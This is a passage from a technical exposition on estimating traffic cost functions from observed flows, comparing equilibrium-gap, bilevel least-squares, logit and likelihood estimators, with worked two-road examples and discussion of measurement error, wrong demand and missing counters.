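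Larger cases were hard to solve, even though the program's size grows only polynomially. When Allen and colleagues gave each of ten players different costs and limited each link to five units, only six of ten trials on a 25-node grid finished within about a day each. None of the corresponding trials on the Sioux Falls network had finished by the time they published.

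## Choosing costs whose predicted flows match the observed ones

Minimising the equilibrium gap never requires the analyst to compute an equilibrium. Another family of estimators computes one at every step. The analyst guesses the parameters, solves the forward problem, compares the predicted flows with the counts, and adjusts the guess until the two agree as closely as possible. If p stands for all the unknown parameters and x̂ for the counts, the task is to choose p to minimise

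L(p) = ½ Σ (x*ₐ(p) − x̂ₐ)²,

where x*(p) minimises the potential Φ(x; p) over all flows that serve the demand, and the sum runs over the links with counters.

This is a two-level, or bilevel, program because one minimisation sits inside another. If the cost functions are strictly increasing, the equilibrium link flows are unique, so each p gives a single x*(p). *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* formulates demand estimation in the same way, with the demands as unknowns and a penalty for deviating from an initial estimate of them.

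The two-level program also works when some links have no counters, because L compares predicted and observed flows only on links with counts. Computing the gap, by contrast, requires the flow on every link, since the gap includes every link's travel cost.

### Error in flow and error in cost

On two roads with straight-line costs, the two losses have a simple relation. Suppose the predicted flow on road 1 is x₁* and the count is x̂₁. If the prediction puts traffic on both roads, their costs at the observed flows differ by (b₁ + b₂)|x̂₁ − x₁*|, so

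equilibrium gap = (b₁ + b₂) × |x̂₁ − x₁*| × traffic on the dearer road.

For the count (9, 3) and the true costs, this is 1.5 × 1 × 9 = 13.5, as before. Both losses are zero when the prediction is exact. Otherwise the gap multiplies the error in flow by the slopes, which are unknown. Flatter costs can therefore reduce the gap even if the predictions get worse.

This happens with the miscounted data from earlier, where the detectors recorded (8, 4), (11, 7) and (12, 12) although the middle flow was really (10, 8). With b₁ = 1 and Δ = a₂ − a₁, the results are:

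| | b₂ | Δ | Predicted flow on road 1 at demands 12, 18, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of gaps | 0.2 | 9.6 | 10, 11, 12 |
| Smallest sum of squared flow errors | 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.33, 10.33, 12.33 |
| True costs | 0.5 | 6 | 8, 10, 12 |

The gap estimate fits two observations exactly, including the wrong one, and misses the correct count of 8 by two units. That miss adds only 1.2 × 2 × 4 = 9.6 to the gap, because the slopes are small and only four units of traffic are on the higher-cost road. Least squares on the flows spreads the error over all three days. The predicted flow on road 1 is linear in demand, so this fit is an ordinary regression line fitted to the points (12, 8), (18, 11) and (24, 12), and can be checked by hand.

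Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, prove that the variational inequality estimator of Bertsimas and colleagues is inconsistent when the data are noisy, so its estimates need not approach the true parameters even as observations accumulate. They explain that noise disturbs the decisions themselves (here, the flows), whereas the estimator minimises how far those decisions are from optimal. The two-level estimator is consistent if the parameters are identifiable, the noise averages to zero, and some technical conditions hold.

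But Aswani and colleagues also prove that the two-level problem is NP-hard in general. They construct a simple inner problem whose solution is a product of three unknown numbers, aᵢbⱼcₖ. Fitting such products to a three-dimensional table of data is known to be NP-hard. This inner problem isn't a traffic model, so the proof doesn't settle how hard the road version is. Aswani and colleagues suggest trying many parameter values when there are at most four or five parameters, because the problem is convex once the parameters are fixed. An analyst could do this for one BPR curve shared by all links, but not for a separate curve on each.

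### Why the loss is not convex

Suppose the analyst knows that b₁ = 1 and Δ = 6, and estimates b₂ from the single observation (8, 4). The predicted flow on road 1 is (6 + 12b₂)/(1 + b₂). The squared error is 4 at b₂ = 0, zero at 0.5, 4 at 2 and 9 at 5. It keeps rising but never exceeds 16, because road 1 can't carry more than the total demand of 12. This loss isn't convex, because a convex function that has started to rise grows without bound.

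In this example the loss still slopes towards the right answer from every starting point, but this is no longer true if a road can be empty. Suppose the analyst knows both slopes, estimates Δ, and starts from Δ = 15. The model then predicts that all 12 units take road 1, and small changes in Δ don't change this prediction. The gradient is therefore zero even though the prediction is wrong by four units, so a gradient-based method stops immediately. The equilibrium gap at the same guess is 36 and falls by 4 for each unit by which Δ falls, so the linear program doesn't get stuck.

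A two-level program can also have several local minima. Josefsson and Patriksson (2005), in *Sensitivity analysis of separable traffic equilibrium equilibria*, give an example from network design, where a planner chooses road capacities to minimise travel and construction costs, knowing that drivers will settle into a new equilibrium. On a version of Braess's network, the planner's objective has two local minima. At one, drivers use all three routes, and at the other, everyone takes the route through the middle link. A search can end at the worse minimum, depending on where it starts. Estimation minimises the error in flow instead, but its lower level is the same kind of equilibrium problem. The usual precaution is to start the search from several points.

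### Differentiating the equilibrium

To improve a guess, the analyst needs to know how the equilibrium flows respond to each parameter. Changing the parameters one at a time and solving the forward problem again each time would take 152 extra solutions per step in the Sioux Falls test of Lee and colleagues, which has 152 parameters. Implicit differentiation avoids these extra solutions by differentiating the conditions that define the equilibrium.

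With two roads in use, the condition is

a₁ + b₁x₁ − a₂ − b₂(d − x₁) = 0.

Changing b₂ by a small amount has a direct effect on the left-hand side, −x₂ per unit, and an indirect effect through x₁, which is b₁ + b₂ times the change in x₁. The two must cancel for the condition to keep holding, so

∂x₁/∂b₂ = x₂/(b₁ + b₂).

The same argument gives the derivative of x₁ as 1/(b₁ + b₂) for a₂, −1/(b₁ + b₂) for a₁ and −x₁/(b₁ + b₂) for b₁. The result for b₂ can be checked by differentiating the explicit formula x₁ = (a₂ − a₁ + b₂d)/(b₁ + b₂), which gives (d − x₁)/(b₁ + b₂), or x₂/(b₁ + b₂) since d − x₁ = x₂. At (8, 4) this derivative is 4/1.5 = 2.67. Raising b₂ from 0.5 to 0.51 should add about 0.027 to the flow on road 1, and the formula gives a new flow of 8.026.

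Each derivative of the loss is the flow error times one of these derivatives. All of these flow derivatives contain the factor 1/(b₁ + b₂), so the analyst can divide the error by b₁ + b₂ once and reuse the result for every parameter. On a network, this shortcut is called the adjoint method, and the analyst solves one linear system instead of dividing. Lee and colleagues build the system from the slopes of the link cost functions and the constraints that keep all traffic moving from its origin to its destination. They obtain the derivatives for all 152 parameters by computing one equilibrium and solving one linear system.

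Language-model agents carried out the calibration in the experiments. Agents with access to the gradient took 1,500 steps and solved the forward problem about 1,500 times. An agent with the same equilibrium solver but no gradient solved it 3,512 times, and its flows were still wrong by 1.5% on average, compared with 0.057% for the agents with the gradient. Accurate gradients make the search for a good fit much faster, but even the better fits had large errors in α and β.

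The flows can't identify a₁ + a₂, and a plain gradient method never changes it, because the derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are equal and opposite. If the method starts from a₁ = a₂ = 5, it ends with free-flow costs that add up to 10, while the true ones add up to 26. It returns a definite value for each cost, but their common level comes entirely from the starting guess.

### When a route comes into use

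These formulas assume that the same routes stay in use when the parameters change slightly. At a demand of 6, this assumption fails for the true costs. All the traffic is on road 1 at a cost of 16, which is also the cost of the empty road 2. If Δ rises slightly, no traffic moves, but if it falls slightly, traffic equal to two-thirds of the decrease moves to road 2. The derivative is therefore 0 in one direction and 2/3 in the other.

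Josefsson and Patriksson work out the same effect on Braess's network. Six units of traffic split evenly between the two outer routes, each with a cost of 83. They set the cost of the empty middle link to 23, so that the route through it also costs 83. Raising the link's cost leaves the flows unchanged, while lowering it by a small amount ε puts 2ε/13 units of traffic on the link.

On a network with several origins and destinations, checking for empty links may not reveal such a point. In another of their examples, one unit of traffic travels from node 1 to node 2, one from 1 to 3, and one from 3 to 2, each on its direct link. The cost of the link from 1 to 2 is twice its flow, and the cost of each other link equals its flow. The trip from 1 to 2 therefore costs 2 on either the direct link or the detour through node 3. Every link carries traffic, yet a slight rise in the cost of the link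 from 1 to 2 diverts some drivers to the detour, while a slight fall leaves the flows unchanged.

Equilibrium flows can even respond infinitely steeply to a change in a cost parameter. Suppose one road costs 10 + r regardless of its flow, the other costs 10 + x² at flow x, and the demand is 1. At r = 0 everyone takes the first road, and for small positive r the second road carries √r. Raising r from 0 to 0.01 therefore moves a tenth of the traffic. BPR functions with β above 1 can cause the same problem, because their slope is zero at zero flow.

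The most widely used formula for these derivatives, which Tobin and Friesz published in 1988, can fail even where the derivative exists. Josefsson and Patriksson show this for two successive pairs of identical roads with traffic split evenly at both. The formula requires an equilibrium that uses exactly three of the four routes, but with an even split drivers must use either two routes or all four. Their own method finds the derivative by replacing each cost function with its tangent line and solving a small traffic problem for the changes in flow. Routes in use can gain or lose traffic, unused routes of equal cost can only gain it, and routes with higher costs stay empty. This gives the correct response in each direction if the solution is unique.

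A search can cross many points where a route comes into use, though it will seldom land exactly on one. Lee and colleagues keep the set of used links fixed when they differentiate, and acknowledge that the derivative may fail where that set changes. In their test, all 76 links carried traffic. Inaccurate equilibria are a more common problem, because errors in the flows can hide small improvements in the loss. Josefsson and Patriksson found that a search can stop too early unless it solves the forward problem very accurately.

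### Logit route choice

If drivers differ in how they perceive costs, routes no longer switch abruptly between used and unused. In the logit model, each driver perceives a route's cost plus a random error and takes the route with the lowest perceived cost. When the errors are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, each route's share of drivers is proportional to e^(−θ × cost). The sensitivity θ is large when the errors are small.

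Costs still depend on the flows, so the shares and the costs must be consistent with each other. Transport researchers call such a state a stochastic user equilibrium. It minimises

Φ(x) + (1/θ) Σ f ln f,

where the sum runs over the route flows f. The additional term keeps every route in use and makes the route flows unique as well as the link flows. As θ grows, the term fades and the solution approaches Wardrop equilibrium. With the true costs and a demand of 12, road 1 carries 6.62 units at θ = 0.1, 7.63 at θ = 1 and 7.95 at θ = 10, compared with 8 at Wardrop equilibrium.

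For two roads, taking logarithms of the ratio of the shares gives

ln(x₂/x₁) = θ(a₁ − a₂) + θb₁x₁ − θb₂x₂.

Every cost parameter appears multiplied by θ, so the counts can determine only the products. To separate θ from the cost parameters, the analyst must fix either θ or one of those parameters. Setting θ = 1 means measuring costs in units of the perception error. If the analyst instead knows that b₁ is one minute per unit of flow, the counts determine θ.

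Each observation gives a linear equation in the three products θ(a₁ − a₂), θb₁ and θb₂, so three different demands are generally enough to find all of them. Wardrop flows, by contrast, determine only two ratios. The extra information comes from how drivers split between roads with unequal costs. It is hard to use if drivers are very sensitive to cost. At θ = 10 the flow on road 1 is within 0.05 units of the Wardrop value, so a small counting error would hide the difference.

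Guarda and Qian extend the logit model to several attributes of a route, such as time and tolls, each with its own coefficient. In a simplified version of their example, two roads take the same time, traffic is too light to cause delays, and road 1 has a one-dollar toll. If 3 of 12 drivers take road 1, the toll coefficient is ln(3/9) = −1.10 per dollar. The coefficient on time could be anything, because both roads take equally long. If drivers don't care about the toll, the expected split is even, but an analyst with a single noisy count is as likely to infer that they like tolls as that they dislike them. Guarda and Qian therefore develop significance tests for the coefficients.

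Their coefficients already include the scale factor, which they set to 1. They warn that analysts often overlook this factor when taking coefficients from travel surveys. If travel time is the only attribute, just the sign of the survey coefficient carries over, because the perception errors behind the traffic counts may have a different spread. *Learning Behavioral Parameters of Network Equilibrium Models from Aggregate Mobility Data* (Hong and Kim, 2026) fixes the scale of route choice at 1 for the same reason in its model of Los Angeles County.

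Guarda and Qian trace the idea of estimating θ from traffic counts to a 1974 paper by Robillard, which required counts on every link and treated link costs as given. Anas and Kim found in 1990 that ignoring the effect of traffic on costs biases the estimate of θ, and that least squares worked better than maximum likelihood. A two-level program includes this effect, but the loss is still not convex, because the shares flatten out as the coefficients become large. Guarda and Qian therefore use a version of gradient descent that uses only the gradient's direction, not its length, so that the search doesn't slow down where the loss is nearly flat.

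### A likelihood from drivers who copy one another

Maximum likelihood requires a probability for every possible flow, and Wardrop's theory predicts only one flow. Fujishima and colleagues obtain probabilities by modelling how individual drivers revise their routes:

1. At each step, one randomly chosen driver may revise.
2. The driver looks at other drivers with the same origin and destination, and considers copying one of them.
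3. The probability of ending up on a given route is proportional to the number of other drivers on it times e^(−cost/η), where η measures the noise in decisions. The cost includes the congestion that the driver would add.

They also place one imaginary driver on each route who never leaves it, so that an empty route can come back into use.

If this process runs for long enough, the probability of finding the traffic in a given state settles down to

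e^(−Φ/η)/κ,

where Φ is the potential for individual drivers and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The example with 12 drivers shows why. When 8 drivers are on road 1 and 4 on road 2, any of 8 drivers could leave road 1, and each has 5 drivers to copy on road 2, including the imaginary one. For the reverse move, from 7 and 5, there are 5 drivers who could leave road 2 and 8 to copy on road 1. The products are both 40, so the head counts cancel. Only the costs affect the relative probability of the two states, and the difference in cost for the driver who moves equals the difference in potential.

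With the true costs and η = 1, the potential is 185 for the 8–4 split, 185.5 for 7–5 and 186 for 9–3. The long-run probabilities of these splits are 48%, 29% and 18%.

Here κ is a sum of only 13 terms, one for each possible number of drivers on road 1. On a real network, the number of states is astronomical, and κ changes with every guess of the parameters. Fujishima and colleagues avoid the sum by letting the number of drivers grow. The exponents then grow in proportion to the number of drivers, so the most probable state dominates the sum, and its logarithm depends only on the minimum of the potential. Apart from the constant factor 1/η, the log-likelihood per driver becomes

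−[Φ(x̂; p) − min Φ(x; p)],

where Φ is now the fluid potential and the minimum is over all flows that serve the demand. The best parameters are those that bring the potential of the observed flow closest to its minimum. Computing that minimum is the ordinary forward problem.

When two roads are in use, the difference in potential is ½(b₁ + b₂)(x̂₁ − x₁*)². It includes the squared error in flow, as least squares does, and also depends on the slopes, as the equilibrium gap does. For the three counts with the error at a demand of 18, and with b₁ = 1, minimising this difference gives b₂ = 0.48 and Δ = 6.6. These values are close to the least-squares estimates and far from those that minimise the gap.

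The difference in potential is also easier to minimise than the error in flow. By the envelope theorem, the derivative of the minimum with respect to a parameter is the derivative of Φ at the equilibrium flow, with that flow held fixed. This avoids differentiating the equilibrium, and the difference has no kink where a route comes into use, as long as the link flows are unique. If the costs are linear in the unknown parameters, the difference is also convex, because Φ(x̂; p) is linear in p and the minimum of linear functions is concave. At the earlier guess of Δ = 15, where least squares had a zero gradient, the derivative of the difference is 4.

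Fujishima and colleagues tested the method on Sioux Falls, where the known free-flow times fix the unit of cost. From the exact equilibrium flows for α = 0.15 and β = 4, the method returned 0.1498 and 4.0010. To find standard errors they used a bootstrap, which means simulating new data from the fitted model and estimating the parameters again. Across 300 simulated data sets, the estimates were:

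| | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.151 | 0.003 | 0.150 to 0.158 |
| β | 3.987 | 0.027 | 3.925 to 4.001 |

The errors are small, though α tends to be slightly too high and β slightly too low, which is the trade-off described earlier. These errors hardly matter for setting tolls. Tolls based on the estimates lowered total travel cost by about 3.818%, compared with 3.819% for tolls based on the true parameters.

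The standard errors are probably too small for real data. Fujishima and colleagues set η to 1 instead of estimating it. Its value doesn't affect the best-fitting parameters, but it determines how far the simulated flows stray from equilibrium. They also started the simulation at equilibrium and took a data set after every 500 revisions, so consecutive data sets are very similar. The whole simulation had 150,000 revisions, so if total demand is about 396,000 trips, as Lee and colleagues report for the standard Sioux Falls demand, roughly two-thirds of the drivers never had a chance to revise.

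### A test without congestion

All of these tests used data from models with congestion. *Congestion or Temperature?* (Mouzouni, 2026) tests what an estimator returns when there is no congestion, using the routing of text inside a neural network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. One can treat the tokens as drivers and the experts as parallel roads. If expert i has quality qᵢ and receives a share μᵢ of the tokens, its cost is −qᵢ + γμᵢ, and the logit rule determines how the tokens divide among the experts. The congestion coefficient γ is the slope of every road's cost function.

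Mouzouni compares three ways of estimating γ from the qualities and the observed shares:

- The equilibrium fit solves for the equilibrium shares at each γ and picks the γ whose shares are closest to the observed ones. This is a two-level estimator.
- The one-step fit puts the observed shares into the costs, computes the logit response to those costs, and picks the γ for which the response is closest to the observed shares. It doesn't solve for an equilibrium.
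- The normalised fit first divides all qualities by their average absolute value.

The synthetic data had 64 experts and a logit sensitivity of 1. Without noise, the equilibrium and one-step fits recovered γ exactly, while the normalised fit had a median error of 24.5%. With moderate noise in the qualities, the median errors were 54.5% for the equilibrium fit, 21.7% for the one-step fit and 62.3% for the normalised fit. So the two-level estimator isn't always more accurate, at least when the noise is in the known part of the costs and not in the flows.

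Three further tests changed the qualities in a controlled way:

| Change to the qualities | True γ | Normalised fit | Equilibrium fit | One-step fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0, 0.5 or 1 to all | 10 | 22.2, 49.2, 37.8 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Multiply by 0.5, 1 or 2 | 10 | 109, 22.2, 0.01 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Multiply by 0.5, 1 or 2, no congestion | 0 | 11.5, 3.0, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.29, 1.2 | 0.09, 0.28, 1.2 |

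Adding the same number to every quality, like adding the same number of minutes to every parallel road, changes nobody's choice. But it changes the average absolute value, and therefore the normalised estimate. In the last row, the normalised fit returned a γ of up to 11.5 for data with no congestion.

The other two fits also returned small positive values in that row, because the tokens in this test had different preferences. For example, suppose there are two roads with no congestion, and θ = 1. Half the drivers prefer road 1 by 3 units of cost, and the other half prefer road 2 by 1 unit. Then 95% of the first group and 27% of the second take road 1, or 61% overall. An analyst who knows only the average preference of 1 unit for road 1 would expect 73%. Congestion would also make the split more even, so a model with γ = 2.5 reproduces the 61% even though there is none.

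A lower sensitivity θ has the same effect. Mouzouni shows that when the shares are nearly equal across M experts, congestion acts like an increase of γ/M in the temperature 1/θ. The data then determine only the sum 1/θ + γ/M, so an analyst who assumes the wrong value for θ will attribute the error to congestion.

An earlier version of the paper applied the normalised fit to 14 training checkpoints of a real model, OLMoE-1B-7B, and reported that congestion rose and then fell during training. Mouzouni withdrew that finding. In the new analysis, which also estimates the temperature and doesn't allow negative γ, the estimate of γ is zero in 223 of 224 cases (16 layers at each checkpoint). Larger values of γ fit these data almost as well, so Mouzouni doesn't conclude that the router has no congestion.

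## Measurement error, wrong demand and traffic out of equilibrium

The estimators described so far assume that demand is known and that the observed flows are at or near equilibrium for that demand. In practice, detectors miscount, demand figures are out of date, and drivers may still be adjusting to recent roadworks. These errors bias the estimated costs in different ways, so a precaution against one may not help with another.

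### Noisy counts

As before, let b₁ = 1 and Δ = a₂ − a₁. When drivers use both roads, x₁ = Δ + b₂x₂, so the simplest way to estimate the costs is to plot the counts on road 1 against those on road 2 and fit a straight line. Its slope is b₂ and its intercept is Δ. The exact flows (8, 4), (10, 8) and (12, 12) lie on a line with slope 0.5 and intercept 6.

Now suppose the detector on road 2 makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the analyst collects many days of data at each of the three demands. The errors scatter the points sideways, which makes the fitted line too flat. In large samples its slope is the true slope times

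variance of x₂ / (variance of x₂ + variance of the errors) = 10.67 / (10.67 + 4) = 0.73.

The analyst therefore gets b₂ = 0.36 and Δ = 7.1. This is errors-in-variables bias, and more data doesn't reduce it, because the estimate converges to 0.36. Independent errors in x₁ would make the slope estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

If both detectors have errors of this size, the analyst can also regress x₂ on x₁ and invert the slope, which gives b₂ = 1.25. The true value lies in the wide range between 0.36 and 1.25.

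If the analyst knows demand from some other source, a better method is to regress x₁ on demand. The equilibrium flow is x₁ = 4 + d/3, and the slope s equals b₂/(1 + b₂), so b₂ = s/(1 − s). Errors in the counts are unrelated to the demand figures, so they don't flatten this line, and the estimate of b₂ approaches 0.5 in large samples. A precise estimate can require a lot of data. With errors of 2 in x₁ and ten days at each demand, the standard error of b₂ is about 0.17.

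The total demand has to come from a source other than these counts. If the analyst gets it by adding the two noisy counts, the errors in x₁ appear on both sides of the regression, which raises the slope from 0.333 to 0.375 and gives b₂ = 0.6.

An analyst who knows only whether demand was light, medium or heavy can average the counts within each group before fitting the first line. Averaging ten mornings cuts the variance of the errors from 4 to 0.4, and the estimate of b₂ rises from 0.36 to 0.48. But averaging does not remove systematic errors. If the detector on road 2 misses every tenth vehicle, the estimate will be 0.56 no matter how many mornings the analyst averages.

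### Why noise favours flat costs

Minimising the equilibrium gap itself biases the estimates towards flat cost functions because, when the observed flows are noisy, even the true costs leave a gap, while equal constant costs leave none. A normalisation rules out constant costs but does not remove the bias.

Suppose the analyst has counts from two mornings at each demand. On one morning the count is one unit too high on road 1 and one unit too low on road 2, and on the other the errors are reversed. The six observations are (9, 3), (7, 5), (11, 7), (9, 9), (13, 11) and (11, 13).

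| | b₁ | b₂ | Δ | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 90 |
| Smallest sum of gaps with b₁ = 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 67.2 |
| Smallest sum of gaps with known free-flow times | 0.55 | 0 | 6 | 38.2 |

Regressing x₁ on demand recovers the true costs exactly, because the errors cancel at each demand level. The errors don't cancel in the gap, and flatter costs reduce the gap, as they did with the miscounted data earlier.

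Even with known free-flow times, the estimate in the last row is poor. *On learning Game-Theoretical models with Application to Urban Mobility* (Thai, 2017) builds these times into the cost functions to exclude trivial solutions, and they do so here, since constant costs of 10 and 16 would leave a total gap of 288. But the best fit still has a road 2 that never slows down, and it predicts a flow of 11 on road 1 at all three demands. With errors half as large, the estimates are b₁ = 0.67 and b₂ = 0.13, still far from the truth. Fixing b₁ at 1 works better here because it keeps one of the slopes from shrinking.

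Thai illustrates the weakness of gap minimisation with an example outside traffic. Some process picks the value x ≥ 0 that minimises (x − a)², and the analyst estimates a from many measurements of x. Because x can be arbitrarily large, any measurement below a has an infinite gap. The method must therefore set a to the smallest measurement, so a single low reading determines the estimate, however many accurate readings there are.

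Traffic is less fragile, because demand limits how much of it can move. If the analyst has ten mornings of correct counts at each of the three demands and one miscount of (11, 7), the true costs still have the smallest sum of gaps, because any other pair of straight lines with b₁ = 1 would leave gaps on at least twenty of the correct mornings. Minimizing the sum of gaps therefore works well when there is a rare large error, but badly when there are small errors every day. Minimizing the largest gap would work poorly in both cases.

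Thai's remedy is to estimate the true flows along with the costs, minimising a weighted sum of the equilibrium gap at the estimated flows and the distance between those flows and the counts. The method reduces to gap minimisation when nearly all the weight is on the distance, because the estimated flows then equal the counts. Putting nearly all the weight on the gap forces the estimated flows to be equilibria, so the method approaches the two-level program. With 20 random measurements around a true value of 10, putting at least 90% of the weight on the gap gave an estimate of 9.2, while gap minimisation gave a much lower one.

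The analyst must still choose the weights and a measure of distance. Thai suggests squared distance for ordinary random errors and absolute distance when a few readings may be badly wrong. The program is also harder to solve because it multiplies unknown flows by unknown cost parameters. Thai's algorithm updates the flows, the node labels and the parameters in turn.

Counts from many days are useful only if the costs were the same on all of them, and costs may differ between wet and dry mornings. *Large-scale inverse learning of user equilibrium via multiconvex optimization* (2026) estimates a potential function from many days of noisy link flows and lets the function depend on conditions such as the weather and the day of the week. Under its assumptions, the parameter estimates approach the true values as the data accumulate. The model predicts a separate equilibrium for each set of conditions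 instead of one average traffic pattern.

### Wrong demand

Regressing on demand works only if the demand figures are right. Suppose the analyst counts only road 1 and uses demand figures that are 10% too low. The counts are still 8, 10 and 12, but the analyst pairs them with demands of 10.8, 16.2 and 21.6. The regression slope is then 0.37 instead of 0.33, which gives b₂ = 0.59 and Δ = 6.35.

Subtraction gives road 2 flows of only 2.8, 6.2 and 9.6 units, when it really carries 4, 8 and 12. Because so few drivers seem to use the road, the analyst concludes that it clogs more quickly than it does. The fit is perfect, so the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data.

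If the demand figures are instead 2 units too low every day, the estimate of b₂ is correct and Δ comes out at 7. If they contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the line is too flat again, and the estimate of b₂ falls to 0.4.

Such errors may matter little for a forecast that uses the same faulty demand figures. In the earlier example, the city widens road 2 and so halves its slope. At a true demand of 18, the analyst whose figures are 10% too low would predict a flow of 8.6 on road 1, when the correct flow is 8.4. The wrong slope largely compensates for the wrong demand, but it would no longer do so if the city later replaced its demand figures with accurate ones and kept the old cost functions.

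### Estimating demand and costs together

Without reliable demand figures, the analyst can treat demand as another unknown. This doesn't work with a counter only on road 1, because every new count comes with a new unknown demand. The counts 8, 10 and 12 are consistent with b₂ = 0.5 and Δ = 6 at demands of 12, 18 and 24, but also with b₂ = 1 and Δ = 4 at demands of 12, 16 and 20. A second counter, on road 2, would solve the problem here, but on a network with many origins and destinations, even counters on every link usually wouldn't be enough.

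Russo and Vitetta (2004), in *Updating O/D Matrices and Calibrating Link Cost Functions Jointly from Traffic Counts*, point out that estimating demand from counts may already have many solutions, and that adding unknown cost parameters makes the problem even more underdetermined. They therefore also use an initial estimate of demand and measured travel times on some links. Their method minimises a weighted sum of the distances between estimated and initial demand, predicted and counted flows, and predicted and measured travel times.

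They tested it on a small artificial network with four zones and seven two-way roads, using exact flows and travel times on eight links. The starting values for demand and the cost parameters differed from the true ones by random amounts. The mean squared errors for variations of 20%, averaged over ten sets of starting values, were:

| | Demand | Travel costs | Flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 26.0 | 16.5 | 30.9 |
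| Demand adjusted, cost parameters left wrong | 16.4 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Demand and cost parameters adjusted together | 13.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Demand adjusted, true cost parameters given | 10.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Joint estimation reduced all three errors compared with adjusting demand alone. Part of the improvement probably comes from the travel times, which the demand-only method did not use. With starting errors of 10%, the joint method corrected the costs but did no better on demand. In the last row, the flows and travel costs are exactly right but the demand is still wrong, so even an analyst who knew the cost functions could not have recovered demand from these measurements.

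Wollenstein-Betech, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Estimation of OD Demands and Cost Functions in Transportation Networks*, use only flows. Their two-level program adjusts demand and one congestion curve shared by all links until the predicted flows match the counts. It also requires the curve to nearly solve the kernel version of the gap problem. In their test on Braess's network, 4,000 vehicles travelled between one origin and one destination, and the true curve was 1 + x, where x is the ratio of flow to capacity. The search started from 5,500 vehicles and the default BPR curve, and ended with 4,035 vehicles and the curve 1 + 1.45x.

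The estimated flows were within 1.6% of the true flows on every link, although the estimated curve was 45% too steep. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues explain that drivers on this network respond the same way to the true and estimated curves. This would be expected if the two routes in use had nearly equal free-flow times, since the slope then cancels from the equilibrium condition. The researchers expect the error to shrink with more observations, but observing further demands would help only if those demands changed which routes drivers use or how the costs compare.

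A later version, *Joint Data-Driven Estimation of Origin-Destination Demand and Travel Latency Functions* (Wollenstein-Betech, Sun and colleagues, 2022), compares several methods on artificial data. One keeps the BPR curve fixed and adjusts only demand, another alternates between adjusting demand and adjusting the curve, and the joint method changes both in every step. On Braess's network, with the steeper true curve 1 + 0.45x⁴, the joint method brought the flow error close to zero and came closest to the true demand. The method with the fixed curve stopped at a higher flow error because no change in demand could make up for the wrong curve.

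On a network based on the highways of eastern Massachusetts, with 8 nodes, 24 links and 56 origin–destination pairs, the joint method again did best. But its demand estimates improved only until the ninth step, then got worse as the search continued to adjust the curve. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues could see this because they had generated the data. An analyst with real counts sees only the flow error and can't tell from it when to stop. The improvement in demand was also modest. The search started from no traffic, and its best result removed at most about a third of the initial error.

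The joint method can diverge if its steps are too large. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues attribute this to the method's use of constraints from the previous step. Its approximate derivatives may also contribute, because they are calculated as if all additional demand took the currently shortest route. In the two-road example, one more unit of demand actually adds a third of a unit to road 1 and two-thirds to road 2. The alternating method improves more slowly but always converges, though not necessarily to a good solution.

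Most other methods for estimating demand penalise departures from an initial estimate, as Russo and Vitetta do. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues leave the penalty out so that the result doesn't depend on a prior guess. But when many demand patterns fit the counts equally well, the result without a penalty depends on where the search starts and when it stops. An initial estimate from a dated travel survey may be a better guide.

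### Links without counters

Most links have no counter, so the equilibrium gap cannot be computed directly. *A multi-convex approach to latency inference and control in traffic equilibria* (Thai, Hariss and Bayen, 2015) estimates cost functions from equilibrium flows on only some of the links and uses these estimates to set tolls. Its experiments show that sensor placement is important.

In the two-road example, if demand is known, a counter on either road is enough, because subtracting its count from the demand gives the flow on the other road. A counter on the approach road, before the fork, adds no information, because it only measures the known demand.

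Thai's weighted program handles missing counts the same way as noisy ones. It treats all link flows as unknowns, and only those with counters have to stay near a measured value. Thai tested it on a model of the Los Angeles highways with 44 nodes and 122 links. The free-flow times, capacities and demands were known, and all links shared one unknown curve, a polynomial of degree six. The data were four equilibria, computed at 50%, 80%, 100% and 120% of the usual morning demand.

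With counters on all links, the estimated curve matched the true one very well. Thai also tried ten counters in the congested area near central Los Angeles, four in the same area, and four at the edge of the network. The four at the edge added nothing, because the demand figures already determined the flows there. The experiment depends heavily on the shared curve, which allows a few busy links to determine the costs of all the others. If every link had its own curve, the curve of a link without a counter would affect the data only through the traffic that link draws from links with counters.

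Other kinds of data can make up for missing traffic counters. *Estimating network flow and travel behavior using day-to-day system-level data* (Guarda, Battifarano and Qian) combines several data sources to estimate network flow and travel behaviour together. Its model is consistent with logit route choice and learns a separate demand matrix for each period.

### How far a small gap can be from equilibrium

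The third source of error is that drivers may not be in equilibrium when the detectors count them. If the costs are strongly monotone, the bound √(ε/γ) given earlier limits how far the observed flows can be from equilibrium. Bertsimas and colleagues take this bound from research on algorithms that compute equilibria, where it helps decide when to stop the computation.

The proof is short. Let x̂ be an observed flow with gap ε, x* the equilibrium and f the vector of link costs.

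1. At the observed costs, rerouting traffic from x̂ to x* saves at most ε, so f(x̂)ᵀ(x̂ − x*) ≤ ε.
2. At the equilibrium costs, no flow is cheaper than x*, so f(x*)ᵀ(x̂ − x*) ≥ 0.
3. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives (f(x̂) − f(x*))ᵀ(x̂ − x*) ≤ ε.
4. Strong monotonicity says that the left-hand side is at least γ‖x̂ − x*‖², so ‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ √(ε/γ).

The constant γ measures how strongly costs respond to changes in traffic. When γ is large, drivers lose a lot of time if traffic is far from equilibrium, so a small total loss means traffic must be close to equilibrium.

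The square root makes the bound looser near equilibrium. In the two-road example, the bound for the flow (9, 3) was three times the true distance. The flow (8.1, 3.9) is 0.14 from equilibrium, but its gap is 1.215 and the bound is 1.27, nine times the true distance. When the costs have a potential, Thai gives a similar bound, √(2r/γ), where r is the potential at the observed flow minus the potential's minimum value. For these two roads, this bound equals the true distance.

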